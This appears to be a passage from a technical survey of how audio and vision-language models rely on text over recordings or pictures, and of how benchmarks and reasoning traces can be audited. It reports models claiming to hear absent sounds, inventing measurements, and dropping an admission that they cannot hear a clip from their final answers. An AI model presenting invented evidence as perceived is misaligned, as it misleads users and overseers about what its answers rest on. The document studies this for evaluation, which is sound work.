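The following numbers are invented, to illustrate how the ratios differ. Suppose a tester has 100 recordings, each with a false description, and tells a model to answer from the recording. From the recordings alone, the model gets 80 right. With the false descriptions added, its answers are:

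| Result from the recording alone | Follows recording | Follows text | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 28 | 47 | 5 | 80 |
| Wrong | 2 | 13 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 30 | 60 | 10 | 100 |

The tester then replaces the false descriptions with true ones, and 19 of the 20 wrong answers become right. Finally, the tester replaces each recording with a transcript or written account of it, and the model follows the false text in 6 of the 100 items.

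- **Adversarial text influence rate:** 52 of the 80 right answers became wrong, so the rate is 52 / 80 = 65%. Dividing by all 100 items, as the printed formula does, would give 52%.
- **Faithful text influence rate:** 19 / 20 = 95%.
- **Text dominance ratio:** 60 / (60 + 30) = 66.7%. If the questions had offered only two answers, as in ALME, the ten other answers would have had to go to one side or the other.
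- **Text dominance ratio with two texts:** 6 / 100 = 6%, if every other answer follows the account of the recording.
- **Accuracy and trap rate, as in DEAF:** 30% and 60%.

The same set of answers thus gives figures from 52% to 66.7% for how strongly the text affects the model. A tester comparing two published rates has to check the denominator of each.

The ten answers that follow neither source also matter when judging a remedy. In *One Waveform, Two Stories*, Wang, Li and Yoshino (2026) found that some prompts made models follow false spoken claims about a sound less often without making their answers more accurate. In the example, a new prompt could move 20 answers from "follows text" to "neither". The trap rate would fall from 60% to 40%, but accuracy would still be 30%.

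### When following the text is reasonable

Captions and transcripts are usually right, so relying on them may be sensible. Qwen2-Audio identified the emotion in MCR-Bench's recordings only 41.8% of the time. If descriptions in ordinary use are right 90% of the time, the model should follow them. The MCR-Bench prompt lets the model choose which source to follow, so the benchmark's emotion results can't show that following the text was a mistake.

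Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, tested a version of this idea with pictures. They blurred images and scrambled words by degrees, and modelled a preference for the text's answer as

$$s = \beta_T e_T + \beta_V e_V + \pi_0$$

Here $s$ is the log-odds of the text's answer over the picture's. The terms $e_T$ and $e_V$ are the evidence the text and the picture each provide alone, and $\beta_T$ and $\beta_V$ are the weights the model puts on them. The term $\pi_0$ is the model's preference from the question alone. The formula accounted for 69% to 86% of the variation in the preferences of four small open models.

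In undamaged inputs, the text was 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as the picture, largely because it stated the answer outright while the model had to interpret the picture. On questions about real-world scenes, for example, the text was 2.88 times as strong for Qwen3.5-4B, and the model gave text about 0.675 times the weight it gave pictures. The text therefore had about 1.94 times as much influence as the picture (2.88 × 0.675). So a model can follow the text most of the time even though it gives pictures more weight. Barua and colleagues don't claim that the models behave optimally.

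Other results suggest that models do rely on text too much. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez, 2026) used videos, sounds and descriptions that people recognised about equally well, at 93% to 95%. Replacing the description with a wrong one lowered ten models' accuracy by 19.5 points on average, compared with 6.1 points for the video and very little for the sound. This weakens the objection but doesn't refute it, because sounds that are easy for people may still be hard for the models.

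*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) allows for that by estimating how reliable each source is for each model. An ideal observer with the same error rates would have given the image a weight of 0.15 to 0.54, but the models gave it 0.01 to 0.49. The balance also varies with the task. In *Which Source Wins?* (2026), most models moved away from degraded text more readily than from degraded images on arithmetic problems, but on charts they moved away from degraded images more readily. GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.5-Flash showed the same pattern on charts.

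If a user tells a model to answer from the recording, the fact that captions are usually reliable is no longer a good reason to follow one. The user may be checking the caption against the recording, and a model that follows the caption will confirm the caption's errors. Li and colleagues tested this instruction on recordings of short spoken commands. Qwen2-Audio answered correctly for 98.1% of the recordings alone and 89.8% when they came with unrelated text. When a conflicting description followed the recording, it gave the recording's answer only 20.2% of the time. Neither poor recognition nor distraction from extra text explains a drop that large.

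Each control rules out a different explanation for text-following:

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| The recording alone | The model can't recognise the sound |
| Unrelated text | Any extra text distracts the model |
| True text with the same warning | The model reverses whatever the text states |
| A transcript in place of the recording | The model ignores the instruction whatever the evidence |
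| The two sources in the opposite order | The model favours whichever source comes last or first |
| An instruction to trust the text | The model always prefers one source, whatever the user wants |

### Obeying the text or inventing a sound

The ratios don't separate a model that repeats the caption's "dog" from one that claims to hear a dog, and only the second invents evidence. A user who reads "the caption mentions a dog" can still check the recording, but "I can hear barking" falsely confirms the caption.

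The wording of a question determines how much a model claims by answering it. "Which animal is it?" doesn't specify whether to answer from the text or the sound. *DEAF* asks what environment the background sounds suggest, so even an answer that follows the text is a claim about the sound. Multiple-choice questions rarely let a model explain its answer or point out the conflict. Al Nazi and colleagues include an option to abstain and count it as correct when human annotators found the evidence insufficient or contradictory.

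A tester can separate the two faults by asking for a free-form answer that states what the recording contains and what the text claims. For the cat recording, the best reply is "The recording has a cat, but the caption mentions a dog." In the example with 100 items, 20 of the 60 answers that followed the text might cite the description, while the other 40 might report hearing the sound, and only those 40 would count as invented evidence.

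The tester can then check where an invented sound came from by changing the caption from a dog to a sheep and leaving the recording alone. If the model now reports bleating, it took the sound from the caption. If it still reports barking, it may have mistaken the cat in the recording for a dog.

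## Measuring how much of a benchmark score needs the picture or the recording

A conflict test makes the text point to a different answer from the picture or recording. In an ordinary benchmark they usually point to the same answer, so a model can answer correctly from the picture or recording, from the wording of the question or from its memory of the question in its training data. For example, one item in MMAU, a benchmark of audio understanding, asks for the source of "the moo sound", which can be identified as a cow without the recording.

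A model that answers "cow" from the question alone is inventing evidence only if it claims to have used a recording it never received, for example by writing that it can hear a low moo from inside a barn. Most benchmarks grade only the final letter or word, so the model gets full marks either way. When Asadi and colleagues left out the pictures, models often described an image that would lead to their chosen answer and didn't mention the clues in the text that they had used.

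A tester can measure how much of a score depends on the pictures or recordings by running the whole benchmark again without them and leaving everything else unchanged.

### The mirage score

Asadi and colleagues turn the two results into a ratio:

$$\text{mirage score} = \frac{\text{accuracy without the picture}}{\text{accuracy with the picture}} \times 100\%$$

Without any pictures, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro kept an average of 70% to 80% of their accuracy across six benchmarks. The figures for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical benchmarks at the upper end.

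The ratio is easy to misread because lucky guesses count towards it. VQA-RAD, one of the medical benchmarks, consists of yes/no questions. A model that gets 80% of them right with the pictures could get about 50% right without them by guessing at random. Its mirage score would be 62.5%, although it had found no clues in the text at all. Subtracting the accuracy expected from guessing, $c$, corrects for this:

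$$\text{chance-corrected score} = \frac{\text{accuracy without the picture} - c}{\text{accuracy with the picture} - c}$$

In the VQA-RAD example, the corrected score is zero.

Both versions assume the model always answers. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, selected 175 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that clinicians agreed need the image. Without it, GPT-5 answered 37.7% correctly, well above the 20% expected from guessing. GPT-4o got only 3.4% because it often refused to answer. Refusing was the right response, but it would make the questions look harder to answer from the text alone than they are. Testers should therefore require an answer when auditing a benchmark, as Asadi and colleagues did for their multiple-choice questions, but let the model decline when checking whether it makes up evidence.

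Gu and colleagues also replaced the wrong options with unrelated ones from other questions, which should make a question easier. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 66.3% to 90.9% when it had the images, but fell from 37.7% to 20.0%, the level of chance, when it didn't. Without the images, GPT-5 must have been using something about the original set of options, which it may have memorised.

Models' memory of a benchmark probably raises their mirage scores too. Asadi and colleagues found that naming the benchmark in the prompt made Gemini 3 Pro more accurate without pictures, and they always named it when measuring mirage scores. Real users' questions don't come from a published benchmark, so a model may remember less that helps it answer when a picture is missing.

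### Telling the model to guess

Developers often screen questions by telling a model that the picture is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues call this guess mode and compare it with mirage mode, in which the prompt implies that the picture is there. GPT-5.1 was less accurate in guess mode on all three benchmarks they tried. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, it did better in mirage mode in 23 subjects and in guess mode in five, with two ties. A split this uneven would occur by chance about once in a thousand times.

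Asadi and colleagues infer that the model reasons cautiously from the question when told to guess, but also exploits hidden patterns when it behaves as if it had the picture. The drop in accuracy is good evidence that the prompt's wording matters, but it doesn't establish this explanation. The guess prompt also asked for a written reason, and GPT-5.1 may have declined to answer more often once told the picture was missing. Whatever the cause, a developer who screens questions only with the guess prompt will miss some that a model can answer without the picture.

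### A text-only model that beat radiologists

To test how well a model can do using only textual clues, Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only, 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on 100,000 multiple-choice questions from ReXVQA, a large benchmark about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On the held-out test questions, it outscored all the frontier multimodal models and beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones.

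The text-only model must have got its score from patterns in the questions and options. Prior exposure to the benchmark is unlikely, since Qwen2.5 came out about nine months before ReXVQA. But the model had trained on 100,000 questions from the same source, which gave it a large advantage over a radiologist who had never seen the format. The result proves that a model can get a high score on ReXVQA without reading X-rays, though the multimodal models may not have got their scores that way.

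A model can also succeed without the picture because of what it already knows. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, separate this knowledge from patterns in the benchmark. They split a benchmark's questions into five parts, train a text-only model on four and test it on the fifth, repeating this until they have tested the model on every part. The model's gain over its score before training measures how much it can learn from those patterns.

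VSI-Bench is a set of questions about indoor videos, mostly generated from templates. Training raised the score on it from 24.7% to 42.7%, partly because the answer to more than half of the counting questions is "2". Training made almost no difference on MMMU, the college-level benchmark from which MMMU-Pro was adapted (34.2% before, 33.6% after). But GPT-4o answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions correctly without the images, probably by using knowledge from its earlier training. A developer can fix predictable answers by varying them, but preventing models from relying on general knowledge requires questions that can't be answered with it.

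### B-Clean on MicroVQA

Asadi and colleagues propose B-Clean, a procedure for removing questions that models can answer without the picture. Every model in the comparison first takes the full benchmark in mirage mode. B-Clean discards any question that at least one model answered correctly, and the models then answer the remaining questions with the pictures. The researchers did not use an optional step in which a trained text-only model finds more questions to discard.

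They tried B-Clean on MicroVQA, a set of 1,042 multiple-choice questions about microscope images. Without the images, GPT-5.1 answered 456 correctly, Gemini 2.5 Pro 468 and Gemini 3 Pro 335. Removing the 802 questions that at least one model answered correctly left 240. The table adds mirage scores calculated from these counts. The chance correction uses 22.0%, the accuracy that *MicroVQA* (Burgess, Nirschl and colleagues, 2025) gives for random guessing. This is slightly above 20% because some questions have fewer than five options.

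| Model | With images | Without images | Mirage score | Chance-corrected | With images, after B-Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 55% | 15.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 71% | 55% | 22.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% | 22% | 23.2% |

The counts also contradict the paper's claim that every model's score without images was larger than its gain with images added. Gemini 3 Pro scored 32.1% without images and gained 36.7 points from adding them.

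The way B-Clean chooses questions has a large effect on the scores in the last column, so the low scores don't necessarily mean that the models can barely read microscope images.

### What B-Clean removes

The procedure removes lucky guesses along with questions that are answerable from the text. If three models guessed independently on questions with five options, the share that at least one of them got right would be

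$$1 - 0.8^3 = 48.8\%$$

B-Clean would therefore discard about half of a flawless benchmark. At MicroVQA's actual guessing rate of 22.0%, it would discard 52.5%, or about 547 questions.

We can roughly estimate how many correct answers were lucky guesses by assuming that each model either got the answer from the text or picked an option at random. GPT-5.1 would then have got about 291 answers from the text and another 165 by luck. For Gemini 3 Pro, about 199 of the 335 correct answers would be lucky guesses.

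The overlap between the models also suggests that chance played a large part. If their successes were unrelated, 219 questions would remain on average, which is close to the actual 240. The three models would mostly have answered the same questions if a fixed group were answerable from the text. Text clues on MicroVQA therefore seem to be weak hints spread over many questions. This is plausible because Burgess and colleagues had already used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to find questions that were answerable without the image, and had rewritten those questions. The models agreed more on MMMU-Pro, where 428 questions remained, compared with the roughly 251 expected if their successes were unrelated.

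B-Clean also discards much of the evidence that a model used the images. GPT-5.1 answered about 641 questions correctly with the images and 456 without, so it got at least 185 right only with the image. Only 37 of these are among the remaining 240 questions. B-Clean removed the other 148 or more because one of the Gemini models had answered them without the image.

A model can answer a question correctly without the image even when the question requires it. Burgess and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a field and the question "what color is the grass?" A model may guess green and be right, but the grass could have been brown, and the model would need to see the picture to know.

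### Why a score can fall below chance

GPT-5.1's score of 15.4% is 37 correct answers out of 240, while random guessing among five options would get about 48. The shortfall could be bad luck, because with a sample this small the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 21%, which includes the 20% expected from guessing. But the selection would also lower the score.

Every remaining question is one that GPT-5.1 got wrong without the image. If it relies on the same expectations when it has the image, it will tend to repeat the same wrong answer. If it ignored the images and never changed its answers, it would score zero on the cleaned benchmark, well below random guessing. Weak vision must also contribute to the low score, because a model that could read the images well would have corrected many of those answers. The 15.4% reflects both effects, so it doesn't measure how well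 GPT-5.1 reads microscope images.

The results on the other benchmarks are more favourable. On MMMU-Pro, the three models still scored between 67.1% and 72.8% after cleaning. None of them had answered the remaining questions correctly without the pictures, so these scores are strong evidence that the models used the pictures.

Asadi and colleagues also report that GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places in the rankings on two of the three benchmarks after cleaning. The two models were then 1.1 points apart on MMMU-Pro and 2.0 points apart on MedXpertQA-MM, a medical benchmark. Those gaps are about five and ten questions, too few to show which model is better. The researchers say that B-Clean's scores are only for comparing the models used in the cleaning, and that some questions answerable without the picture may remain.

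### A fairer way to clean a benchmark

The simplest alternative is to keep all the questions and publish the scores with and without the pictures, along with the chance-corrected ratio. This gives an estimate of the overall effect of text clues, and nobody has to decide which answers were lucky.

If a developer wants to remove questions, repeated runs would make the choice more reliable. For example, each model could answer every question ten times without the picture, with the options in a new order each time, and the developer could discard only the questions that some model got right at least six times. A model guessing at random among five options would reach six only about 0.6% of the time, so three such models would remove about 2% of the questions, compared with 49% with a single run. Asadi and colleagues used a setting that makes answers vary between runs, so repetition would probably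 have saved many of the questions they discarded.

Repeating the questions can't remove every lucky guess, because a model may consistently prefer one option for no good reason, and that option will sometimes be correct. A developer can reduce this problem by using one group of models to choose the questions and comparing a different group on them.

The cleaned benchmark also needs a new run without the images. The first such run can't serve as a baseline because cleaning removed every question answered correctly in it, which leaves a score of zero on the rest. GPT-5.1 scores 15.4% on the cleaned benchmark with the images. If it scored about 15% in a new run without them, the images would hardly have helped. If it scored 5%, they would have helped with about one question in ten.

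Brown and colleagues used hand-written rules to remove 54% of VSI-Bench's questions, targeting those with predictable answers. As another control, they removed the same number of questions at random. For a model trained on similar questions, the targeted removal widened the gap between its scores with and without the video from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Random removal left the gap at 12.4, so the choice of questions mattered. When they removed 100 questions from MMMU, the gap for another model rose from 6.7 to 7.5 points, no more than random removal could produce.

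### Audio benchmarks without the audio

*All That Glitters Is Not Audio* (Foo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran the same kind of audit on eight audio-language models. To test them without audio, it left the recordings out entirely instead of substituting silent clips, which can themselves change a model's answers. Its text-prior rate, the equivalent of the mirage score for sound, is accuracy without audio divided by accuracy with it. The rate averaged 65.1% on MMAU, 60.5% on MMAR and 72.1% on MMAU-Pro.

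These averages also include lucky guesses. The table gives raw and chance-corrected results for five of the models on MMAU, where guessing yields 25%.

| Model | With audio | Without audio | Text-prior rate | Chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 75.0% | 60.9% | 81.2% | 72% |
| Qwen3-Omni Instruct | 77.4% | 56.6% | 73.1% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 74.8% | 48.7% | 65.1% | 48% |
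| Phi-4-Multimodal | 60.4% | 29.0% | 48.0% | 11% |
| DeSTA-2.5 | 65.2% | 28.1% | 43.1% | 8% |

Without audio, DeSTA-2.5 keeps 43.1% of its score, but guessing would produce nearly all of that. Audio Flamingo 3 can answer many of the questions from text. Correcting the average accuracies of all eight models for guessing puts the share of the score kept without audio at 45% for MMAU, 29% for MMAR and 42% for MMAU-Pro. Text clues are a serious problem on all three benchmarks, though a smaller one than the uncorrected range of 60% to 72% would imply.

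Foo and colleagues also tested each system's original language model, which had no audio training. Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni both build on Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 45.5% on MMAU. After audio training, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 48.7% and Audio Flamingo 3 scored 60.9%, both without audio. So training on audio can make a model better at answering audio questions from text alone.

The effect of removing the audio varies with the subject. It lowered the models' scores by 27.7 points on MMAU's speech questions but only 2.9 points on MMAU-Pro's questions about everyday sounds. On MMAU-Pro's open-ended questions, the models scored slightly higher without the audio (67.9% against 66.0%). Open-ended answers give a model more room than a single letter does to describe sounds it never received, so they deserve a closer look.

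### How much of the recording a question needs

A question may need only a small part of the recording. Foo and colleagues call this side of the problem audio reliance. They cut each clip into two to five equal parts and asked the same question about each part.

A question counts as needing audio if the model answers it correctly with the full clip and incorrectly without it. On average, between 22.2% and 30.4% of questions met this condition. Only 3.0% to 4.2% of those needed the full clip, or about 1% of all questions.

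That share is probably too low because a question counts as needing the full clip only if the model fails on every part. With four options and five parts, a model guessing independently on each part would get at least one right about 76% of the time ($1 - 0.75^5$). Most questions that need the whole recording could therefore end up in the wrong category. A better test would count a question as answerable from one part only if the model did reliably better than chance on that part over several runs. Even so, the models kept much of their accuracy with only part of a clip, so these benchmarks are a weak test of whether a model can follow a long recording.

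### Audio-visual benchmarks without the sound

For video with sound, a tester can remove the pictures or the sound separately. In *OmniReasoning*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3.5-Plus, which received only the pictures from several audio-visual benchmarks, with Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, which also received the sound. The figures here for OmniReasoningBench, their own benchmark, are for questions about the content of the video itself.

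| Benchmark | Pictures only | Pictures and sound |
|---|---|---|
| Daily-Omni | 68.8% | 84.6% |
| JointAVBench | 60.4% | 74.1% |
| WorldSense | 57.9% | 62.8% |
| OmniVideoBench | 44.9% | 53.8% |
| OmniReasoningBench, multiple choice | 17.2% | 42.7% |
| OmniReasoningBench, open-ended | 8.7% | 41.9% |

The two columns come from different models, so the gaps don't measure the value of sound exactly. But the first column alone shows that a model can do well on the four older benchmarks without a soundtrack.

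OmniVideoBench shows how quickly a cleaned benchmark can go out of date. Its developers started with about 2,500 questions and used Gemini 2.0 Flash to remove those it could answer from only the pictures or only the sound. They then used a text-only model to find questions with textual clues, which they removed or rewrote, leaving 1,000. In NJU-LINK Team's *OmniVideoBench* (2026), Gemini 2.0 Flash scores 41.5% with both inputs but only 31.3% without sound. The developers cite this drop as evidence that the pictures aren't enough, but they had used the same model to filter the questions, which partly explains its low score without sound. Qwen3.5-Plus, a newer model, later scored 44.9% from the pictures alone, more than Gemini 2.0 Flash scored with both.

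Lin and colleagues built OmniReasoningBench to require both pictures and sound. They keep a question only if a model answers it correctly with both, but fails with the question alone, the pictures alone and the sound alone. Luck can affect this process too, since a model may guess correctly when given both.

They therefore ran a second check, giving credit for a question if a model answered it correctly from either the pictures alone or the sound alone. On open-ended questions, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 20.3% this way, but 46.9% with both inputs together. On multiple-choice questions, the figures were 37.1% and 53.3%. The open-ended result is more convincing because a model is much less likely to guess the right answer without options to choose from.

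## Checking whether the reasoning rests on the input

Running a benchmark without its recordings shows how much of the total score depends on them, but not whether a particular answer does. A reasoning trace often lists what the model heard, but the model can invent items on this list, so the trace alone doesn't show this either. A tester has to check both whether the trace depends on the recording and whether the answer depends on the trace.

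A model can pass either check and fail the other. If it invents a siren and concludes that there is an emergency, the answer follows from the trace, but the trace doesn't match the recording. If it correctly describes a siren and then answers "a birthday party", the trace is accurate but doesn't support the answer.

### Whether longer reasoning reduces invention

Seth and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to the questions in AHA-Eval, their benchmark about absent sounds. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-Omni accepted an absent sound when asked written questions.

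| Question | Absent sound | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Random | 23.58% | 13.56% |
| Explicit | Plausible | 28.32% | 21.59% |
| Implicit | Random | 68.74% | 82.90% |
| Implicit | Plausible | 79.19% | 86.87% |

The average of the four rates hardly changes (50.0% before, 51.2% after), so reporting only the average would hide both effects. A likely reason for the split is that an explicit question leads the model to reason about whether the sound is present. An implicit question leads it to reason about something else, such as how far away the sound is, and each step then builds on the false premise that the sound is there.

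Reasoning also led to more false reports when a voice in the recording mentioned a randomly chosen sound that was not present. When asked to describe everything it heard, Qwen2.5-Omni reported the absent sound in 68.87% of cases without the extra sentence and 79.38% with it.

Other evidence on audio is mixed. Guo and colleagues describe an early study, Audio-CoT, in which step-by-step prompts improved accuracy on easy and medium questions but sometimes confused models on hard ones.

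In *SonicBench*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested models' basic hearing with 2,400 questions about properties such as pitch, loudness and duration. Three of the models have a thinking mode that users can turn on or off. Only MiMo-Audio improved noticeably with it on, from 59% to 64%, where guessing yields 50%. Part of that gain came from correcting a bias on counting questions, where MiMo-Audio without thinking chose option A more than 90% of the time, even when the researchers reversed the options.

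Sun and colleagues also describe a case in which the model had to compare the reverberation in two clips. It chose the right clip when it answered directly. With thinking on, it wrote a well-organised trace containing false descriptions of the sound, then chose the wrong clip. In another case, MiMo-Audio misjudged whether a sound lasted longer than 2.4 seconds, both with and without thinking. Its trace included a claimed measurement of about 2.5 seconds, made "by listening and timing".

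These two cases show what can happen, but not how often. MiMo-Audio's higher score means thinking corrected more of its answers than it made wrong. A tester should count corrections and new errors separately, because a small net gain can result from many changes in both directions.

For vision, Guo and colleagues report that explicit reasoning has improved models' performance on spatial questions, robot decisions and medical images. But accuracy can improve without the model inventing less. Asadi and colleagues' text-only model, for example, gave accurate answers about X-rays it had never received. Reasoning also doesn't reliably make a model notice that a picture is missing. With thinking turned on, GPT-5.2 answered most of OpenAI's questions about missing charts.

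### Reasoning from an imagined transcript

StepFun-Audio Team's *Step-Audio-R1 Technical Report* (2025) offers an explanation for the poor results in audio. The team had noticed that audio models tended to do better with little or no reasoning, and worse as their traces grew longer. In case studies, the models reasoned as if they had a transcript or a caption instead of a recording, which the team calls textual surrogate reasoning. Asked why a song is melancholy, for example, a model might cite "lyrics mentioning sadness" rather than the minor key and the falling melody.

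The suspected cause is the training data. Developers often use worked examples from text-only models to teach audio models to reason, so the audio models learn to look for evidence in words. This explanation is plausible, but the team bases it on selected cases and doesn't count how often the fault occurs.

One case comes from an earlier stage of the team's own model. A user played a recording and asked what the speaker's voice revealed about their occupation. In its trace, the model wrote that it couldn't hear any audio and that the user might have provided a transcript. It then quoted the speaker's words, including "prior" and "noise parameter", and concluded that the speaker worked in statistics or a related field.

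The model must have processed the speech, since it quoted the words, but it invented the transcript. This matters because a transcript doesn't contain tone or accent, so reasoning that treats the input as only a transcript has no basis for using them.

### How StepFun retrained its model

The team's remedy is a training loop called Modality-Grounded Reasoning Distillation. It starts from a model that has already learned to reason, mostly from text, and has these steps:

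1. Choose questions that need listening, such as ones about timbre, pitch or rhythm, so that a transcript wouldn't be enough.
2. Have the current model answer each question several times, with a prompt that tells it to refer to acoustic features.
3. Keep a trace only if it mentions acoustic features, its steps follow logically and, where a reference answer exists, its answer is correct.
4. Retrain the model on the traces that pass, together with text reasoning examples that preserve its other skills.
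5. Apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely.
6. Repeat the process with the new model.

For audio questions, the reward in the fifth step is

$$R = 0.8 \times [\text{answer correct}] + 0.2 \times [\text{reasoning present}]$$

where each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The second term stops the model from abandoning its traces. Without it, traces shrank from about 3,000 tokens to fewer than 1,500 during training, and accuracy on MMAU was 76.5% instead of 77.7%. On a thousand questions, that difference would amount to only 12 answers.

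This reward does not depend on whether the trace is true, so a model that invents a minor key and still reaches the right answer gets the full reward.

The team also filtered the questions for reinforcement learning, keeping those the model answered correctly in three to six of eight attempts. The questions it always failed often could not be answered from the audio, such as which make of car an engine belonged to. Leaving these out should help limit made-up evidence, because a lucky guess on one of them would earn a reward whatever the reasoning trace claimed.

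### Where the higher scores came from

The resulting model, Step-Audio-R1, did much better on average than its predecessor, Step-Audio 2. The table shows percentage scores.

| Benchmark | Step-Audio 2 | Step-Audio-R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Bench Audio | 59.1 | 98.7 | 96.1 | 92.1 |
| Spoken MQA | 88.8 | 95.2 | 94.8 | 95.3 |
| MMSU | 64.3 | 75.9 | 79.3 | 82.9 |
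| MMAU | 78.0 | 77.7 | 77.4 | 78.9 |
| Wild Speech | 51.1 | 70.6 | 60.0 | 76.4 |
| Average | 68.3 | 83.6 | 81.5 | 85.1 |

More than half of the improvement in the average comes from Big Bench Audio, a set of spoken logic problems. Spoken MQA contains spoken mathematics problems. A model can solve both kinds by recognising the words and reasoning about them as text, which is what the training was meant to stop. On MMAU, which includes music and everyday sounds, Step-Audio-R1 scored slightly lower than its predecessor.

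The scores therefore show that the model gained from reasoning, but they are weak evidence that its reasoning depends more on sound. SonicBench tests this dependence more directly. Step-Audio-R1 scored 63% on it, compared with 72% for Qwen3-Omni's standard version, which has no separate thinking mode in that test, and 91% for people.

### Naming a sound without hearing it

The training loop selects traces that mention acoustic features, but a model can write "descending melody" without detecting one. Correct answers don't rule this out, because a model may guess the answer from the question and then mention features that fit it.

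Two of the examples that the StepFun team chose to demonstrate the model's abilities show the problem. In one, a user asks which background is audible behind a speaker: a train, a church, a concert or street traffic. The trace contains the words "since I can't listen to it, I have to rely on the context given". The model then chooses traffic, on the grounds that the speech is about the size of government and journalists often film interviews in the street.

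The final answer repeats the argument about street interviews but leaves out the admission that the model can't listen to the clip. It also describes the background sound as "subtle but consistent". A user who reads only that answer would think the model had heard the background sound and used the argument as extra support.

In the other example, the model analyses a pop song for a user who wants the opinion of a "music maestro". It names a key, a tempo, a chord progression and loudness levels in decibels. Some of its statements would be false for any song. It says a 33 Hz drone is too low for humans to hear, although human hearing extends down to about 20 Hz, and it calls the interval from C♯ to D♯ a minor ninth instead of a major ninth. It signs off as a conductor with 42 years at the Berlin Philharmonic. Such a trace would easily pass a filter that looks for acoustic vocabulary.

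The team also trained the model to stop denying that it could process sound. An earlier version denied it in 6.76% of 5,000 test responses. Filtering out such denials during retraining lowered the rate to 2.63%, and preference training on 8,000 pairs lowered it to 0.02%, or one response.

This corrects an error, but "I can't hear any audio" is also the right reply when a recording fails to upload, so anyone who uses this remedy should repeat the missing-input test afterwards. The training may also remove a warning sign, since searching traces for phrases like "I can't listen" is an easy way to find answers that don't rest on the recording.

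### Changing the recording

A better check is to alter the recording and see whether the trace changes. Mousavi, Jain and colleagues (2025) did this with Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni in *Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models*. They added noise, replaced parts of each recording with silence, or inserted a voice that repeated an answer. A judge model then compared the new trace with the original on a scale from 1 (contradictory) to 5 (the same meaning).

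The table shows the average similarity on two sets of questions.

| Change to the recording | Model | Animal sounds | MMAU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% silenced | Audio Flamingo 3 | 4.60 | 4.41 |
| 20% silenced | Qwen2.5-Omni | 4.68 | 4.45 |
| 100% silenced | Audio Flamingo 3 | 3.01 | 3.65 |
| 100% silenced | Qwen2.5-Omni | 2.35 | 3.39 |

Given complete silence, Qwen2.5-Omni often produced a grounded trace, writing that there was nothing to hear, but Audio Flamingo 3 often went on describing sounds. Noise with 100 times the power of the original recording had a similar effect, and Audio Flamingo 3's similarity on MMAU was 3.57.

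These scores don't directly measure invention. Two traces for the same question will share some content whatever the recording, since both discuss the same options. MMAU's questions also sometimes reveal the sound, which may be why the similarity stays higher there. To find out how much of the similarity comes from the question, a tester could pair the question with an unrelated recording. The tester should also run the original recording several times, because traces can differ between runs even when the input is the same.

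When the inserted voice repeated a wrong answer, Audio Flamingo 3's accuracy on animal sounds fell from about 75% to about 25%, although the voice was no louder than the original sound. The trace can show whether the model cited the voice or claimed to hear the animal it named.

### Changing the trace

To check the second link, from trace to answer, a tester leaves the recording alone, edits the trace and asks the model to answer from the edited version. If the answer stays the same, the model may have reached it beforehand and written the trace as a justification. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) proposed such tests for text-only models, including cutting the trace short and adding mistakes to it. It also found that smaller models often produced more faithful reasoning than larger ones, so good results for a small model may not carry over to a larger one.

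Mousavi and colleagues applied four edits to the traces of their two audio models:

- They cut off the end of the trace.
- They inserted a mistake and had the model continue from there.
- They replaced words with meaningless filler.
- They paraphrased the trace without changing its meaning.

Paraphrasing the traces left nearly all the answers unchanged, while the other edits changed more answers as they damaged more of the trace. The answers therefore depended on what the traces meant. Cutting off the end is the least informative edit, because a trace often states its conclusion there and the model may copy that conclusion.

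Together with the silence test, these results show that the models base their answers on their reasoning traces, even though the traces don't always match the recording. An invented sound in a trace is therefore likely to affect the answer.

When a false trace doesn't change a model's answer, the result is harder to interpret. The model may have ignored its reasoning altogether, or it may have checked the recording again and rejected the false claim. This problem arose in *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which gave nine models traces made of random words, or well-structured traces about sounds that weren't in the recording. The paper concludes that GPT-4o-audio, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-Omni returned to the recording, and that R1-AQA and Qwen2-Audio ignored the traces, a mode it calls "decoration".

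A tester can separate the two explanations by also changing the recording. Suppose the recording is of a dog, the edited trace describes a cat, and the model still answers "dog". The tester then swaps in a recording of a sheep and keeps the trace about the cat. The model should now answer "sheep" if it checks the recording, but will probably repeat "dog" if it guesses from the question.

### Removing one sound at a time

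Removing a single sound from a mixture is a more precise change than silencing the whole recording, and it tests whether a claim about that sound depends on it. Two unrelated papers from 2026 use such changes, and both call their method TRACE. Both score yes/no answers rather than written reasoning, but a tester can use the same edits to check reasoning traces.

Zhang, Li and Du (2026), in *Right Answers, Inconsistent Evidence*, mixed two or three short recordings and asked whether a particular sound was present. They then removed each sound in turn and asked again. They measured each model's preference for "present" as

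$$M = \log p(\text{present}) - \log p(\text{absent})$$

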